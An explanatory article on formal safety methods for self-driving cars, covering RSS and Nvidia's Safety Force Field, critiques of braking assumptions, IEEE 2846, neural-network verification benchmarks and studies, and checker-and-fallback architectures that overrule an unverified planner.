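A car in city traffic may have twenty road users around it, with far too many combinations of movements to examine. RSS instead checks each road user separately against the car, and each check limits what the car may do. One check might allow acceleration up to 2 m/s², another might rule out any acceleration, and a third might require braking at 4 m/s². Braking at 4 m/s² satisfies all three. Twenty road users therefore require twenty small calculations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a star-shape calculation, with the car at the centre of the star.

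This works only because RSS defines the proper responses so that they never conflict. Suppose RSS also required a front car to speed up a little when another car approaches fast from behind. A car between a braking car ahead and a fast-approaching car behind would then have to brake and accelerate at once. Resolving such conflicts would require considering all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation and a different proof.

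For the same reason, the fifth rule has limits. If another driver fails to respond properly, the car must swerve or brake harder only if that would avoid the crash without breaking any of its obligations to other road users.

### No collisions if everyone complies

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users follow the RSS rules, no collisions can occur, a result they call "utopia". The condition covers human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, as well as the state of vehicles' brakes, so the theorem doesn't predict what would happen in a real city. It does show that the rules are consistent, with no gap between one party's duties and another's that would allow a crash when everyone complies.

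When a single RSS car drives among ordinary drivers, RSS guarantees only that the car will never be *responsible* for a collision. RSS defines the responsible party as whoever failed to respond properly, so a car that always responds properly is blameless partly by definition. The guarantee's value therefore depends on how sound that definition is.

One of the paper's own examples shows that a car can crash without being to blame under RSS. A car is following another along a motorway at 30 m/s when the car in front swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle. Even braking hard, at 10 m/s², the following car needs 45 metres to stop. RSS doesn't require it to leave that much room, because it may assume that the car in front is itself keeping a safe distance from whatever lies ahead. If there is no room to swerve, the following car hits the stationary vehicle despite having complied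 with every rule, while the driver who broke the rules avoids the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that such an accident may have no clear culprit.

Hasuo sees attributing liability as one of the main uses of RSS, since manufacturers now face an open-ended risk of being held responsible. But he notes that the five rules are informal, so the argument that a given proper response follows them is not strictly a theorem. A court could accept the formula for following distance and still disagree about what counts as a reckless cut-in.

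### What a machine-checked proof added

A proof on paper can have a missing step that nobody notices. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) rebuilds the longitudinal part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In the model, a controller may choose any acceleration within its limits while the distance between the cars is safe, and must brake when it isn't. The proof therefore covers every controller that stays within those bounds, whether hand-written or learned. It relies on a property that holds throughout the drive: the rear car's stopping point is never beyond the front car's.

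Strauss and Mitsch proved this for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. They also proved that no shorter distance is safe, because with any smaller gap some sequence of permitted actions ends in a crash. An engineer who finds 40.4 metres too long can therefore only shorten it by justifying a stronger assumption, such as better brakes or a faster response.

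They then connected the model to running code. They proved that a simple concrete controller stays within the permitted bounds and that their translation into Python preserves safety, provided that the computer's rounded arithmetic behaves like exact arithmetic. They also derived a runtime monitor, software that compares what the cars do with what the model allows. In one simulated test, a faulty controller accelerated for one step too many. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when a proper response would still have prevented the collision.

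This work does not prove the sideways rules. A car has to stop before it can change from forwards to reverse, which separates the lengthways cases, but it can drift left and then right without such a pause. The motion model also leaves out tyre friction. The printed formulas omit a ρ² in the distance and a minus sign in the rule for the front car. These look like typing errors, but the theorem holds for the model that the prover checked, so anyone relying on the theorem should look at the model file.

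### Nvidia's version

Nvidia announced a rival model in 2019. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a model in which every road user has a safety procedure, such as braking firmly while following the lane. A car's "claimed set" is all the places it could occupy, moment by moment until it stops, if it brakes at a rate between what this procedure requires and the hardest its brakes allow. Road users must begin their safety procedures, or do something at least as good, before their claimed sets overlap. A claimed set never grows while its owner carries out the procedure, so two sets that are apart when the procedures begin stay apart, and the cars never collide.

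For one car following another, this divides the duties as RSS does: the rear car has to act and the front car may brake. The two models differ when steering and braking are combined. In a traffic jam, a driver may nose diagonally into the next lane at walking pace, without a safe distance from the car behind either sideways or lengthways. Nistér and colleagues argue that a model which measures these two distances separately, and requires at least one to be safe, has to forbid this, while theirs can allow it. Nvidia adds that in a car park or on a road without markings, it isn't clear which direction is sideways. RSS has separate definitions for such places.

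The two models also treat right of way differently. RSS builds it into the safety rules, while Nvidia's Safety Force Field leaves it to another layer of software, so collision avoidance never depends on whether the car has read a traffic light correctly. The drawback is that a car can stop in the middle of a junction, hold up other traffic and still satisfy the Safety Force Field.

In *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019), Mobileye called Nvidia's Safety Force Field a close replica of RSS and complained that it lacked its central ingredient, the safety procedure, apart from one simple example. The two models are clearly similar. Both bound what others may do and require action at the last safe moment, and each has a proof that no collisions happen if everyone complies. The complaint about missing detail is partly fair, because Nvidia's introduction describes several possible procedures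 but gives no braking rates and refers readers to a separate mathematical paper, dated 2017, for the rest. However, the Safety Force Field's joint treatment of steering and braking is a substantive difference from RSS. The two companies compete for the same customers, which may explain the tone of Mobileye's criticism.

### Ice, slopes and unknown brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the RSS distance formula and offers the most useful criticism of RSS. The three researchers wanted RSS to work, and Intel, which owned Mobileye and employed Weast, funded the project.

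They found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. If the braking values in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of where the front car stops. But during the half-second response time, the rear car is still speeding up while the front car slows. If they start less than about 1.9 metres apart, they collide while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues supply an extra term for such cases.

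The original theorem holds under its proof's assumption that the rear car brakes less sharply than the front car. The later KeYmaera X model makes the same assumption, but it is easily broken. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves suggest a higher braking value for robotic cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver, and such a car will sooner or later follow an old lorry that brakes less sharply than it does.

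The assumptions about physics cause wider problems. Braking depends on the grip between tyre and road, on the slope, and on whether the car is turning, because grip used for cornering is not available for braking. In the example, a descent that reduces both cars' braking by 1 m/s² increases the required gap from 40 to about 55 metres. Grip can also differ between two cars on the same stretch of road. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car braking in a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

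The car also doesn't know the values that go into the formula. The front car may have better tyres or upgraded brakes, and the rear car's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. The rear car's sensors also make errors. If they measure the front car's speed as 21 m/s when it is 20 m/s, the rear car will follow 2.6 metres too close. More readings would reduce such errors, but a car that has to brake within half a second can't wait for many of them, and a run of bad readings is always possible.

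A rule that always assumes the worst case would require gaps that nobody would accept on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap for two cars at 25 m/s, with a front car that brakes at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²). The gap is about 40 metres if the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more, but 695 metres if the rear car may be on ice and able to brake at only 0.05 g.

One proposal is to divide the operational design domain into many small regions, called micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another steep roads with patches of ice. Each region has strict bounds on conditions such as braking and slope, and engineers prove safety for the worst case within those bounds. While driving, the car estimates which region it is in and keeps that region's safe distances. It can also use prior expectations to choose a region. For example, it might switch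 to an icy region before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather, or slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may be running after it. Outside all the regions, it falls back on defensive behaviour, such as stopping.

This keeps the proofs simple and the distances tolerable, but the car can still misjudge which region it is in. If it mistakes an icy road for a dry one, the proof for dry roads doesn't apply. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't remove this uncertainty, and they leave the mathematics of switching between regions for later work. They also point out that a region is useful only if the car can tell when it is in that region, which might require testing the brakes occasionally.

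### Who should set the numbers?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already argued that regulators should set the parameters. Assuming that the front car can brake very hard makes the guarantee hold in more situations but worsens traffic. If the assumed braking is infinite, the car has to treat every moving vehicle ahead as stationary. The right compromise cannot be derived mathematically, so they want regulators to decide which behaviour a driver may assume of others, with different values for robotic cars and for wet or icy roads.

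A regulator can reasonably set some of the parameters, such as how hard a driver should expect the car in front to brake, because that depends partly on how much risk people will accept. But how hard the rear car can brake on a particular bend is a physical fact that a regulator can't decide. If the regulator's figure for the front car is too low, a crash may follow for which nobody blames the rear car. If the rear car's figure for its own braking is too high, the car can't brake as hard as it assumed and does not meet its own obligation under the rule.

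IEEE (2022), the international engineering association, found only two such figures in law. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and German rules allow an automated car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². With the German figure, the distance in the worked example rises from 40.4 to 45.4 metres.

The IEEE 2846 standard sets out the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include. It covers assumptions that are "reasonably foreseeable", which it defines as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate. For each of several common situations, the standard lists the quantities that need a bound. When a car follows another vehicle, its safety model must include some maximum braking by the vehicle ahead. When the car passes a pedestrian, the model must include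 some maximum for the pedestrian's sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. A developer can meet the standard with RSS, the Safety Force Field or another safety model.

The standard's overview gives these bounds as symbols without values, and the evidence for particular values is uneven. A review of 30 technical documents for the same working group found average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s for pedestrians on crosswalks. For people crossing elsewhere, one source gave a maximum of 4.6 m/s and others gave 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. A car that allowed for 12.4 m/s at every kerb would barely move, but allowing only for the average walking speed would underestimate people who run.

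The standard excludes errors in perception and prediction and, according to IEEE's working-group page, does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. It therefore does not cover much of what worried Koopman and colleagues.

IEEE 2846 appeared in April 2022, and IEEE still lists it as active. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, describes how developers can choose and justify values for the assumptions. According to the working group's status report, IEEE (2026) published an amendment in May 2026 that adds situations, such as lane changes, and more types of road user. The group's eight voting members at that time included Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, but not Mobileye. The group planned to consider proposals for new work at a workshop in July 2026, though IEEE's page for the standard lists no active projects. Unless a regulator sets the values, each developer still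 has to choose and defend its own.

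## Can the neural network itself be verified?

The RSS proofs hold for any planner that follows the rules, but they do not establish whether a particular planner follows them. Engineers can already check this for hand-written planning software.

### Model checking a motorway planner

Model checking explores every state that a system can reach and tests a condition in each one. König, Heinzemann and colleagues applied it in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* to a behaviour planner that Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, were developing for motorway driving. They checked the part that decides when to move to a faster lane, which is more than 1,000 lines of C++. Software translated the code automatically, so the engineers could repeat the check as the planner changed.

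The model also includes traffic for the planner to react to, on a straight three-lane motorway. Once a second, each of the other cars may choose any whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 m/s², and may begin, complete or abandon a lane change. The only restriction is that the planner's car must still be able to avoid a crash by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s². The condition to check was that the planner's car never hits a vehicle in front of it.

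The model checker found two ways to break this condition. In the first, the nearest vehicle ahead pulled out and accelerated while the next one braked hard. The planner accelerated into the braking car because it tracked only the nearest vehicle ahead in each lane. In the second, the planner decided to move into the free middle lane but waited two seconds before moving. Meanwhile, a car from the far lane merged into the same space, and the planner missed it because it looked only one lane to the side. Both crashes also happened when the engineers replayed them in a simulator with the full driving software. König and colleagues think ordinary testing could have found the same faults, but with considerably more effort.

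Finding a fault is quicker than proving that there are none. A bounded search looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can reveal a crash but can't rule one out. It took up to about a minute with one or two other cars and 20 minutes with ten. An unbounded search can produce a proof. It took 30 seconds with one other car, but between one and seven hours with two and 5.7 days with four. Those runs ended by finding a crash, and others ran for weeks without finishing. König and colleagues obtained a full proof only for a simplified planner of about 100 lines, after fixing both faults. The proof assumes perfect sensors, perfect control of the car, and traffic that changes once a second.

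A neural network is also a program, so in principle the same tools could check one. König and colleagues consider this infeasible for now because of running time and numerical instability. Researchers have therefore developed separate methods for networks.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here is a network with two of them:

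y = 1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x), for x from 0 to 1

Let x be the strength of the fog, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and y the resulting steering error. The ReLUs give 0 and 1 at x = 0, and 1 and 0 at x = 1, so y = 0 in both cases. A tester who tried only a clear day and the thickest fog would find no error. But at x = 0.5, both ReLUs give 0, and y reaches 1.

An exact method finds this by treating each ReLU as a switch that is either on or off. Once the switches are set, the network is a straight-line formula, which is easy to check. When the first ReLU is off and the second is on, x is below 0.5 and y = 2x. When the first is on and the second is off, x is above 0.5 and y = 2 − 2x. They are both off only at x = 0.5 and are never both on. The exact range of y is therefore 0 to 1. Solvers can do this automatically with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some unknowns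 must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1 for each switch.

Two switches can be set in four ways, and 300 switches in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways. A good solver rules out most of these combinations without checking each one, but no known solver can do this quickly for every network.

### Why exact answers are hard to get

The reason comes from 3-SAT, a well-known logic puzzle with a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". The task is to make each letter true or false so that all the conditions hold. In the worst case, the time every known method takes grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that turns such puzzles into ReLU networks.

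The toy network's output y is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring y ≤ 0 forces x to be one or the other, which can stand for false or true. For the condition "a or b or not c", the unit ReLU(c − a − b) gives 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. If we subtract one such unit for each condition from 1, the result reaches 1 only when all the conditions hold. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether an output can reach 1 would therefore solve all of these puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

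This result applies to the worst case, and a network trained to drive is not built to encode a logic puzzle. Progress on ordinary networks has been fast. The competition's oldest benchmark has 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs. When researchers first verified them, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes per check.

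### Bounds instead of exact answers

Bound propagation trades exactness for speed. It passes a range of inputs through the network and computes a range that must contain the output. In the toy network, if x is between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The output then lies between 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

The range from −1 to 1 is correct but too wide, because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent, although they depend on the same x and can't both be 1. If the requirement were that y never falls below −0.5, the network would meet it, but this calculation couldn't prove it. A failed proof is therefore not evidence of a fault until someone finds an input that breaks the requirement.

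Splitting the input range in half gives the exact output range, 0 to 1. For x from 0 to 0.5, the first ReLU is always 0 and the second lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same bounds.

A method called CROWN reaches the same result without splitting. It bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines expressed in terms of x. Over this range, the first ReLU is at most x and the second at most 1 − x. They add up to at most 1, so y can't fall below 0. The best tools in the competition combine such straight-line bounds with repeated splitting, a strategy called branch and bound, and run it on graphics processors.

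A proof also depends on the program that computes it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Rounding is another problem because many verifiers model the network with exact numbers, while a real network computes with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools that find no violation to produce proofs that other software can check.

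### Steering in fog that nobody drove through

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied bound propagation to networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. They used two roads in the CARLA simulator, a highway and an urban main road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network on clear weather alone and another on clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the urban networks had 50,944 and 101,888. They kept the networks small because bounds take more computation as networks grow, and trained them to copy a larger network.

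To describe bad weather mathematically, they took a clear image and, for example, a foggy one from exactly the same position. They then blended the two:

image(s) = clear + s · (foggy − clear), for s from 0 to 1

The verifier has to consider only one unknown number, s, for each position on the road, instead of thousands of independent pixels.

The researchers then decided how much steering error to allow. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has 0.668 metres (2.19 feet) to spare on each side. A small constant steering error, Δ, carries a car with wheelbase L sideways by v²T²Δ / 2L in T seconds at speed v. The researchers used a constant speed of 20 mph (8.94 m/s) and a wheelbase of 3.005 metres, and set T to 1.85 seconds after observing when cars on the highway began to leave their lane. With these values, an error of about 0.84 degrees moves the car 0.668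 metres sideways, so that is the tolerance.

The verifier then bounded how far the weather could move the steering away from the same network's clear-weather steering, at points all along the road. It averaged these changes, on the reasoning that a brief error in one direction cancels a brief error in the other. A network passed if no choice of weather strengths, even a different one at each point, pushed the average beyond the tolerance. The researchers also drove three laps in each condition at full strength. This table compares the results:

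| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | stayed in lane, certified | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Highway, all conditions | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified |
| Urban road, clear only | left lane, refused | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Urban road, all conditions | stayed in lane, refused | stayed in lane, refused | stayed in lane, certified |

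In clear weather, all four networks also stayed in lane and received certificates, but the certificates are uninformative because the change from clear-weather steering is then zero by definition.

The calculated results match the driving results in all six highway cases and four of the six urban ones. The urban cases are the better test because the researchers chose T and the averaging rule using the highway cases.

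Loose bounds didn't cause the refusals in the two cases that disagree. The researchers found specific patterns of fog and darkness, varying from point to point, that pushed the average to about 1.2 times the tolerance. CARLA applies the same fog to the whole road, so no simulated lap could include such a pattern. Real fog comes in patches, but it would rarely push the steering the same way at each of the 133 points on the urban road. Ten strengths at each point would give 10¹³³ combinations. The verifier covered all of them, and every strength in between, in a few minutes, about as long as it takes to drive one test case.

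### Failures between the tests

In the study, a trained network had the same kind of hidden failure as the toy one. On the urban road, full-strength fog changed the average steering of the network trained only on clear weather by 0.69 times the tolerance, and full-strength low sun changed it by 0.37 times. Anyone who checked only full strength would have certified the network for both conditions. But the change reached 1.01 times the tolerance at 41% fog and 1.87 times at 60% low sun.

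These intermediate failures are calculated, not observed, because Ghalan and colleagues did not drive at those strengths. The fog result is also marginal, since the change would be just within the tolerance if T were 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85. The low sun result is much clearer.

The results also raise a problem with the measure. The car left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog and in full-strength low sun, although the calculated change in both conditions was well within the tolerance. A weakness at 41% fog can't explain failures at full strength. One possible reason is the averaging, since a car that drifts too far left in one bend and too far right in the next can leave its lane twice and still have an average error near zero.

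Another possible reason is that the certificate compares the network's steering with its steering in clear weather, which may itself be wrong. The certificate bounds only how much the weather changes the steering, so a network that steers equally badly in sun and fog would get a perfect score. Even the urban network trained on all conditions drifted up to 0.4 metres in clear weather. In low sun, for which it had a certificate, it drifted 0.67 metres, which left no room.

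The study also covers only a narrow part of driving. The network controlled the steering in simulation at a constant 20 mph and did not decide when to stop or yield. The study's results better support using bounds to find conditions worth testing than using them to prove that a car will stay in its lane.

### When the output changes the next input

Ghalan and colleagues bounded the network's response to images from fixed positions. When the network drives the car in closed loop, each steering command changes the car's position and therefore the next image. Reachability analysis accounts for this by starting with a set of possible positions and speeds and computing every command the controller could give. It then uses equations of motion to find every position and speed the car could have one step later, and repeats the process until the end of the manoeuvre. If none of these sets includes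 a collision with an obstacle, the manoeuvre is safe from every starting point in the original set.

This is difficult because small overestimates add up. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre off the centre of its lane, and its controller corrects half the offset at each step. After one step, the car is at most 0.5 metres off. But a simple interval calculation adds an offset between −1 and 1 to a correction between −0.5 and 0.5, and gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the true offset is at most a millimetre, but the calculated maximum is almost 58 metres.

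Better methods bound all the steps together, so that offset and correction can partly cancel, but this still becomes harder as the network grows. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) tried it on a planner with 756 neurons in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, and found that the calculated set grew without limit even though the actual paths stayed close together. They put the practical limit at a few hundred neurons. The steering networks were far larger, but the verifier had to pass through them only once per image, with one unknown number.

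Generative planners, which produce varied trajectories much as image generators produce varied pictures, often have millions of parameters. Nath and colleagues therefore verify a second, much smaller network instead of the planner. They train this network to follow trajectories, and in most of their tests it has two layers of eight neurons. Once the planner proposes a trajectory, they hold it fixed and verify that the small network keeps the robot clear of obstacles and brings it to its goal, for every starting point and every disturbance within set limits.

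Doing this for many trajectories builds a library of verified ones. When the robot is running, the large planner proposes a trajectory, and the robot follows the most similar one in the library. The larger the library, the closer the result is to the planner's proposal. If 5% of the planner's proposals are close enough to a given trajectory and can be followed safely, sampling about 93 proposals gives a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

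For a simulated quadcopter flying past an obstacle, 78.5% of one planner's trajectories were safe when the quadcopter executed them directly, and 94.4% were safe when the small network followed them. Using only verified trajectories guaranteed safety from every starting point in the chosen set. When a vision-language model planned for a simulated ground robot, only 16% of its plans were safe, even with the small network following them, and using the library raised this to 100%. In another test, the quadcopter hit the obstacle only seven times in a million random simulations, so a few thousand runs would probably have found no collisions.

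Nath and colleagues tested ground robots and quadcopters, not cars, among stationary obstacles. The proof for one trajectory of a quadcopter moving in three dimensions took 36 minutes. The robot can check in about an eighth of a second which stored trajectories avoid a new set of obstacles. But in traffic, the obstacles move and react, and the library would need trajectories for a vast number of road layouts. Abdelrahman Sayed Sayed, who works on rail and marine vehicles, explains in AIhub's *Formal verification for safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2026) that his guarantees also still come from calculations made before the vehicle sets off.

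The guarantee also covers only the trajectories in the library, not the planner's decisions. If the planner proposes overtaking when the robot should wait, the library can only keep the robot within the verified region while it overtakes.

### Guarantees with a probability attached

For large systems, Li, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *QUANTIVA*, instead run the complete driving software many times in simulation without looking inside it, and then verify a small model of its behaviour.

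Up to 12 numbers describe each traffic scenario, such as the speed of the car ahead, the density of the fog and the height of the sun. Each simulated run gives the smallest distance between the self-driving car and other road users, which must be at least 0.2 metres. A small network with two layers of 50 neurons learns to predict this distance from the 12 numbers. Fresh simulations then show how far off its predictions can be. If the largest error is λ, a verifier tries to prove that the predicted distance minus λ is at least 0.2 metres everywhere in the scenario.

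The number of fresh simulations, K, determines the strength of the guarantee:

K ≥ (2 / ε) · (ln(1 / η) + 1)

Here ε is the share of cases in which the error may exceed λ, and η is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. Li and colleagues chose ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, which requires 1,582 simulations. A successful proof means, with 99.9% confidence, that the car keeps its distance in at least 99% of cases. They call this "PAC-model safe" (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). If the proof fails but none of the simulations showed a violation, they use the weaker label "PAC safe". Both labels carry the same 99% guarantee, but "PAC-model safe" also requires a model of the system that stays safe throughout.

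They tested Interfuser, a learned driving system that had topped CARLA's public ranking, in nine versions of five scenarios. Five versions earned one of the two labels, at least in part, and the other four contained crashes or near misses. One scenario, in which the car follows a pedestrian, earned only the weaker label, "PAC safe", as a whole. A later search for failures found six violations there in 3,150 runs, which is consistent with the label because it allows violations in 1% of cases. None of the six fell in the part of the scenario with the stronger label.

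The method also revealed that the car was stopping for red lights that were far away or did not exist. Li and colleagues found this when they investigated why the small network predicted distances badly. A search for crashes would miss these faults because the stopped car looked safe.

Simulations took almost all of the time, on average 390 hours for each version of a scenario. The 99% refers to cases drawn evenly from the chosen ranges in a simulator, not to cases as they occur in traffic. Like statistical testing on public roads, the method estimates how often something goes wrong, but its estimate depends on the scenario description. Unlike the methods that analyze the network's internals, it works for a system of any size that a simulator can run.

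### How far verified networks are from driving models

The competition results show what verifiers can now handle. The table gives the best tool's score in three benchmarks, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

| Networks | Parameters | What can vary | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 numbers | 186 of 186 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 numbers | 20 of 21 |
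| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 pixel values | 160 of 200 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its number of parameters, or weights. Verifiers did better on generated images than on the classifiers because only five numbers can vary in the generated-image problems, even though some of the image generators are much larger. The classifier benchmark is also harder because it leaves out the questions that a simple method can answer.

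How a network is built and trained also affects how easily it can be verified. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. In one set of image classifiers with ten categories, a network trained to withstand changes of up to two brightness levels out of 255 classified about 84% of images correctly, and verifiers could prove that its answer stayed correct under every change in that range for 66% of images. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to eight levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

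Recent driving models are mostly larger than any of these. Nvidia tested versions of Alpamayo-R1, the vision-language-action model described earlier, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The largest network Ladner and colleagues describe, an image classifier, has 138 million. Alpamayo-R1 also uses transformers, the design behind large language models. Transformers are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. The competition's benchmark for image transformers uses networks with about 70,000 parameters, one hundred-thousandth as many as the largest Alpamayo-R1. The designers had to simplify these networks, which classify only about 60% of images correctly.

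*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes bounds for a much larger transformer, the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2. The calculation relies on a safety factor chosen by experiment, so it is not strictly a proof. For one size of input change, a factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the cases, but some of the certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 produced no wrong certificates in 450 trials, but certified only 40% of the cases.

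### Describing what a camera can see

Even if a verifier could handle networks of seven billion parameters, someone would still have to specify the set of images to check. The usual set contains a recorded image and every image that differs from it by a small amount in each pixel. This set is easy to define but represents changes in weather poorly. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a set wide enough to include a night-time version of a daytime image also includes countless images that no camera could take.

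Road signs show the same problem. One competition benchmark uses networks that recognise German traffic signs and allows every pixel to change by up to 15 brightness levels. A branch in front of the sign changes some pixels by far more than that, so a proof for that range doesn't cover it.

Blending two images is closer to real weather, but it also has limits. Shadows move as the sun sets, so a half-and-half mixture of a clear image and one with low sun doesn't match what a camera records when the sun is halfway down. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard physical formula for fog. It reproduced CARLA's foggy images fairly well, but it affected the network far more than the simulator's own fog did. They had to leave out rain because CARLA renders it with a random element that a blend of two images can't represent.

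Another option is to generate the images with a second network. In the competition's benchmark of generated images, a generator produces each picture from a few numbers that set the distance to a vehicle ahead and vary the surroundings. The verifier then checks whether the network being verified estimates the distance correctly for every setting of those numbers. This comes closest to a requirement about the road, because it concerns distances in metres rather than pixel values. But it covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that these include everything a camera might record.

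The limits of scale and description affect different kinds of new situation. The set of inputs for an untested speed or fog density is fairly easy to describe, so faster verifiers would help directly. Verifying the aircraft networks once took days and now takes minutes, which gives some reason for optimism. A faster verifier would not help with the cable hanging from a delivery van until someone had described the images in which a cable might appear. Engineers can avoid both limits by proving properties of a small hand-written checker instead, although the checker still relies on its sensors to detect the cable.

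## Can a simple checker make an unverified planner safe?

Engineers who can't verify a planner can put a much smaller program between the planner and the car's controls, and verify that program instead. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. The planner drives as long as the car stays within safe limits. When the car is about to leave them, a switch transfers control to a fallback, a simple controller that may drive slowly and uncomfortably but avoids collisions. Engineers also call this a doer/checker design, and Waymo's validation layer is similar.

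Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, explain why this helps with proofs. A proof about the whole car relies on facts about the fallback, the switch and the car's motion, but not on how the planner works, because the switch can always overrule the planner. Developers can therefore use a planner with seven billion parameters and retrain it every week without redoing the proof.

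### Accepting one step at a time

The switch has to act early, because braking may no longer help once a collision is close. It therefore accepts a step from the planner only if the fallback could still keep the car safe afterwards.

In the earlier example, two cars travel at 20 m/s and RSS requires a gap of about 40.4 metres. Suppose the gap is 42 metres and the front car holds its speed. The rear car's planner outputs a plan to accelerate at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second, then outputs the same plan again.

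| | Rear car's speed | Gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20.0 m/s | 42.00 m | 40.4 m |
| After one step | 20.2 m/s | 41.99 m | 41.5 m |
| After two steps | 20.4 m/s | 41.96 m | 42.7 m |

The checker accepts the first step but rejects the second because the gap has hardly changed and a faster car needs more room to stop. The rear car doesn't have to brake hard at this point, since the checker would still accept a proposal to hold its speed.

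The safety proof is again an induction:

1. When the car sets off, a safe fallback exists.
2. Suppose a safe fallback exists now and the planner proposes a step. If one would still exist after the step, the checker accepts, and the car is in the same position at the next check.
3. If not, the car carries out the fallback that exists now. It returns control to the planner only when it can do so safely.

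The front car might also brake at 8 m/s² while the rear car accelerates during the first step. The gap would then be 41.95 metres, less than the 43.5 metres the formula requires. The checker's forecast would be wrong, but the cars would not collide, because the formula allows half a second for reacting and the checker detects the problem after a tenth of a second. If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², it stops about 14 metres behind the front car. The second step would not have caused a crash by itself, but it would have used up part of the allowance for unexpected braking like this.

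A switch can also work without using the planner's proposal. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, modelled a car that has to stop at a chosen point. Their switch takes over from the planner if two more control cycles of maximum acceleration could leave the car unable to stop in time. They worked out this condition while trying to complete the proof.

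With this method, a slow switch has to intervene very early. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 metres to stop. The switch has to intervene 15.6 metres before the stopping point if a control cycle lasts a tenth of a second, and 48.5 metres before it if a cycle lasts a whole second.

### A second fallback behind the first

Braking in lane is easy to verify, but a car with a fault may need to reach the hard shoulder. Eberhart and colleagues studied a car that has to cross two lanes of traffic and stop at a set point on the shoulder. Their main fallback plans the whole manoeuvre, including whether to merge ahead of another car or behind it. It relies on the other cars holding their speed. If one of them brakes or accelerates, a second fallback takes over and keeps the RSS distance.

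They proved that if the other cars hold their speed, the fallbacks bring the car to the stopping point without a collision. They also proved that if the others change speed, the car still avoids collisions but may not reach the shoulder. This weaker guarantee assumes that cars behind keep a safe distance, because the car can't prevent a rear-end collision by braking.

The researchers then ran simulations with a prototype planner from Mazda. The planner generated many candidate paths and chose the best with a scoring formula. It was not learned, but the proof treats all planners the same way. There were no collisions, and the self-driving car reached the shoulder in every run in which the other cars did not brake. In one run, a car in the next lane braked while the self-driving car was speeding up to merge. The second fallback slowed the self-driving car, then returned control to the main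 fallback, which completed the original merge. In another run, the other car braked for longer, and the main fallback merged behind a car it had planned to merge ahead of.

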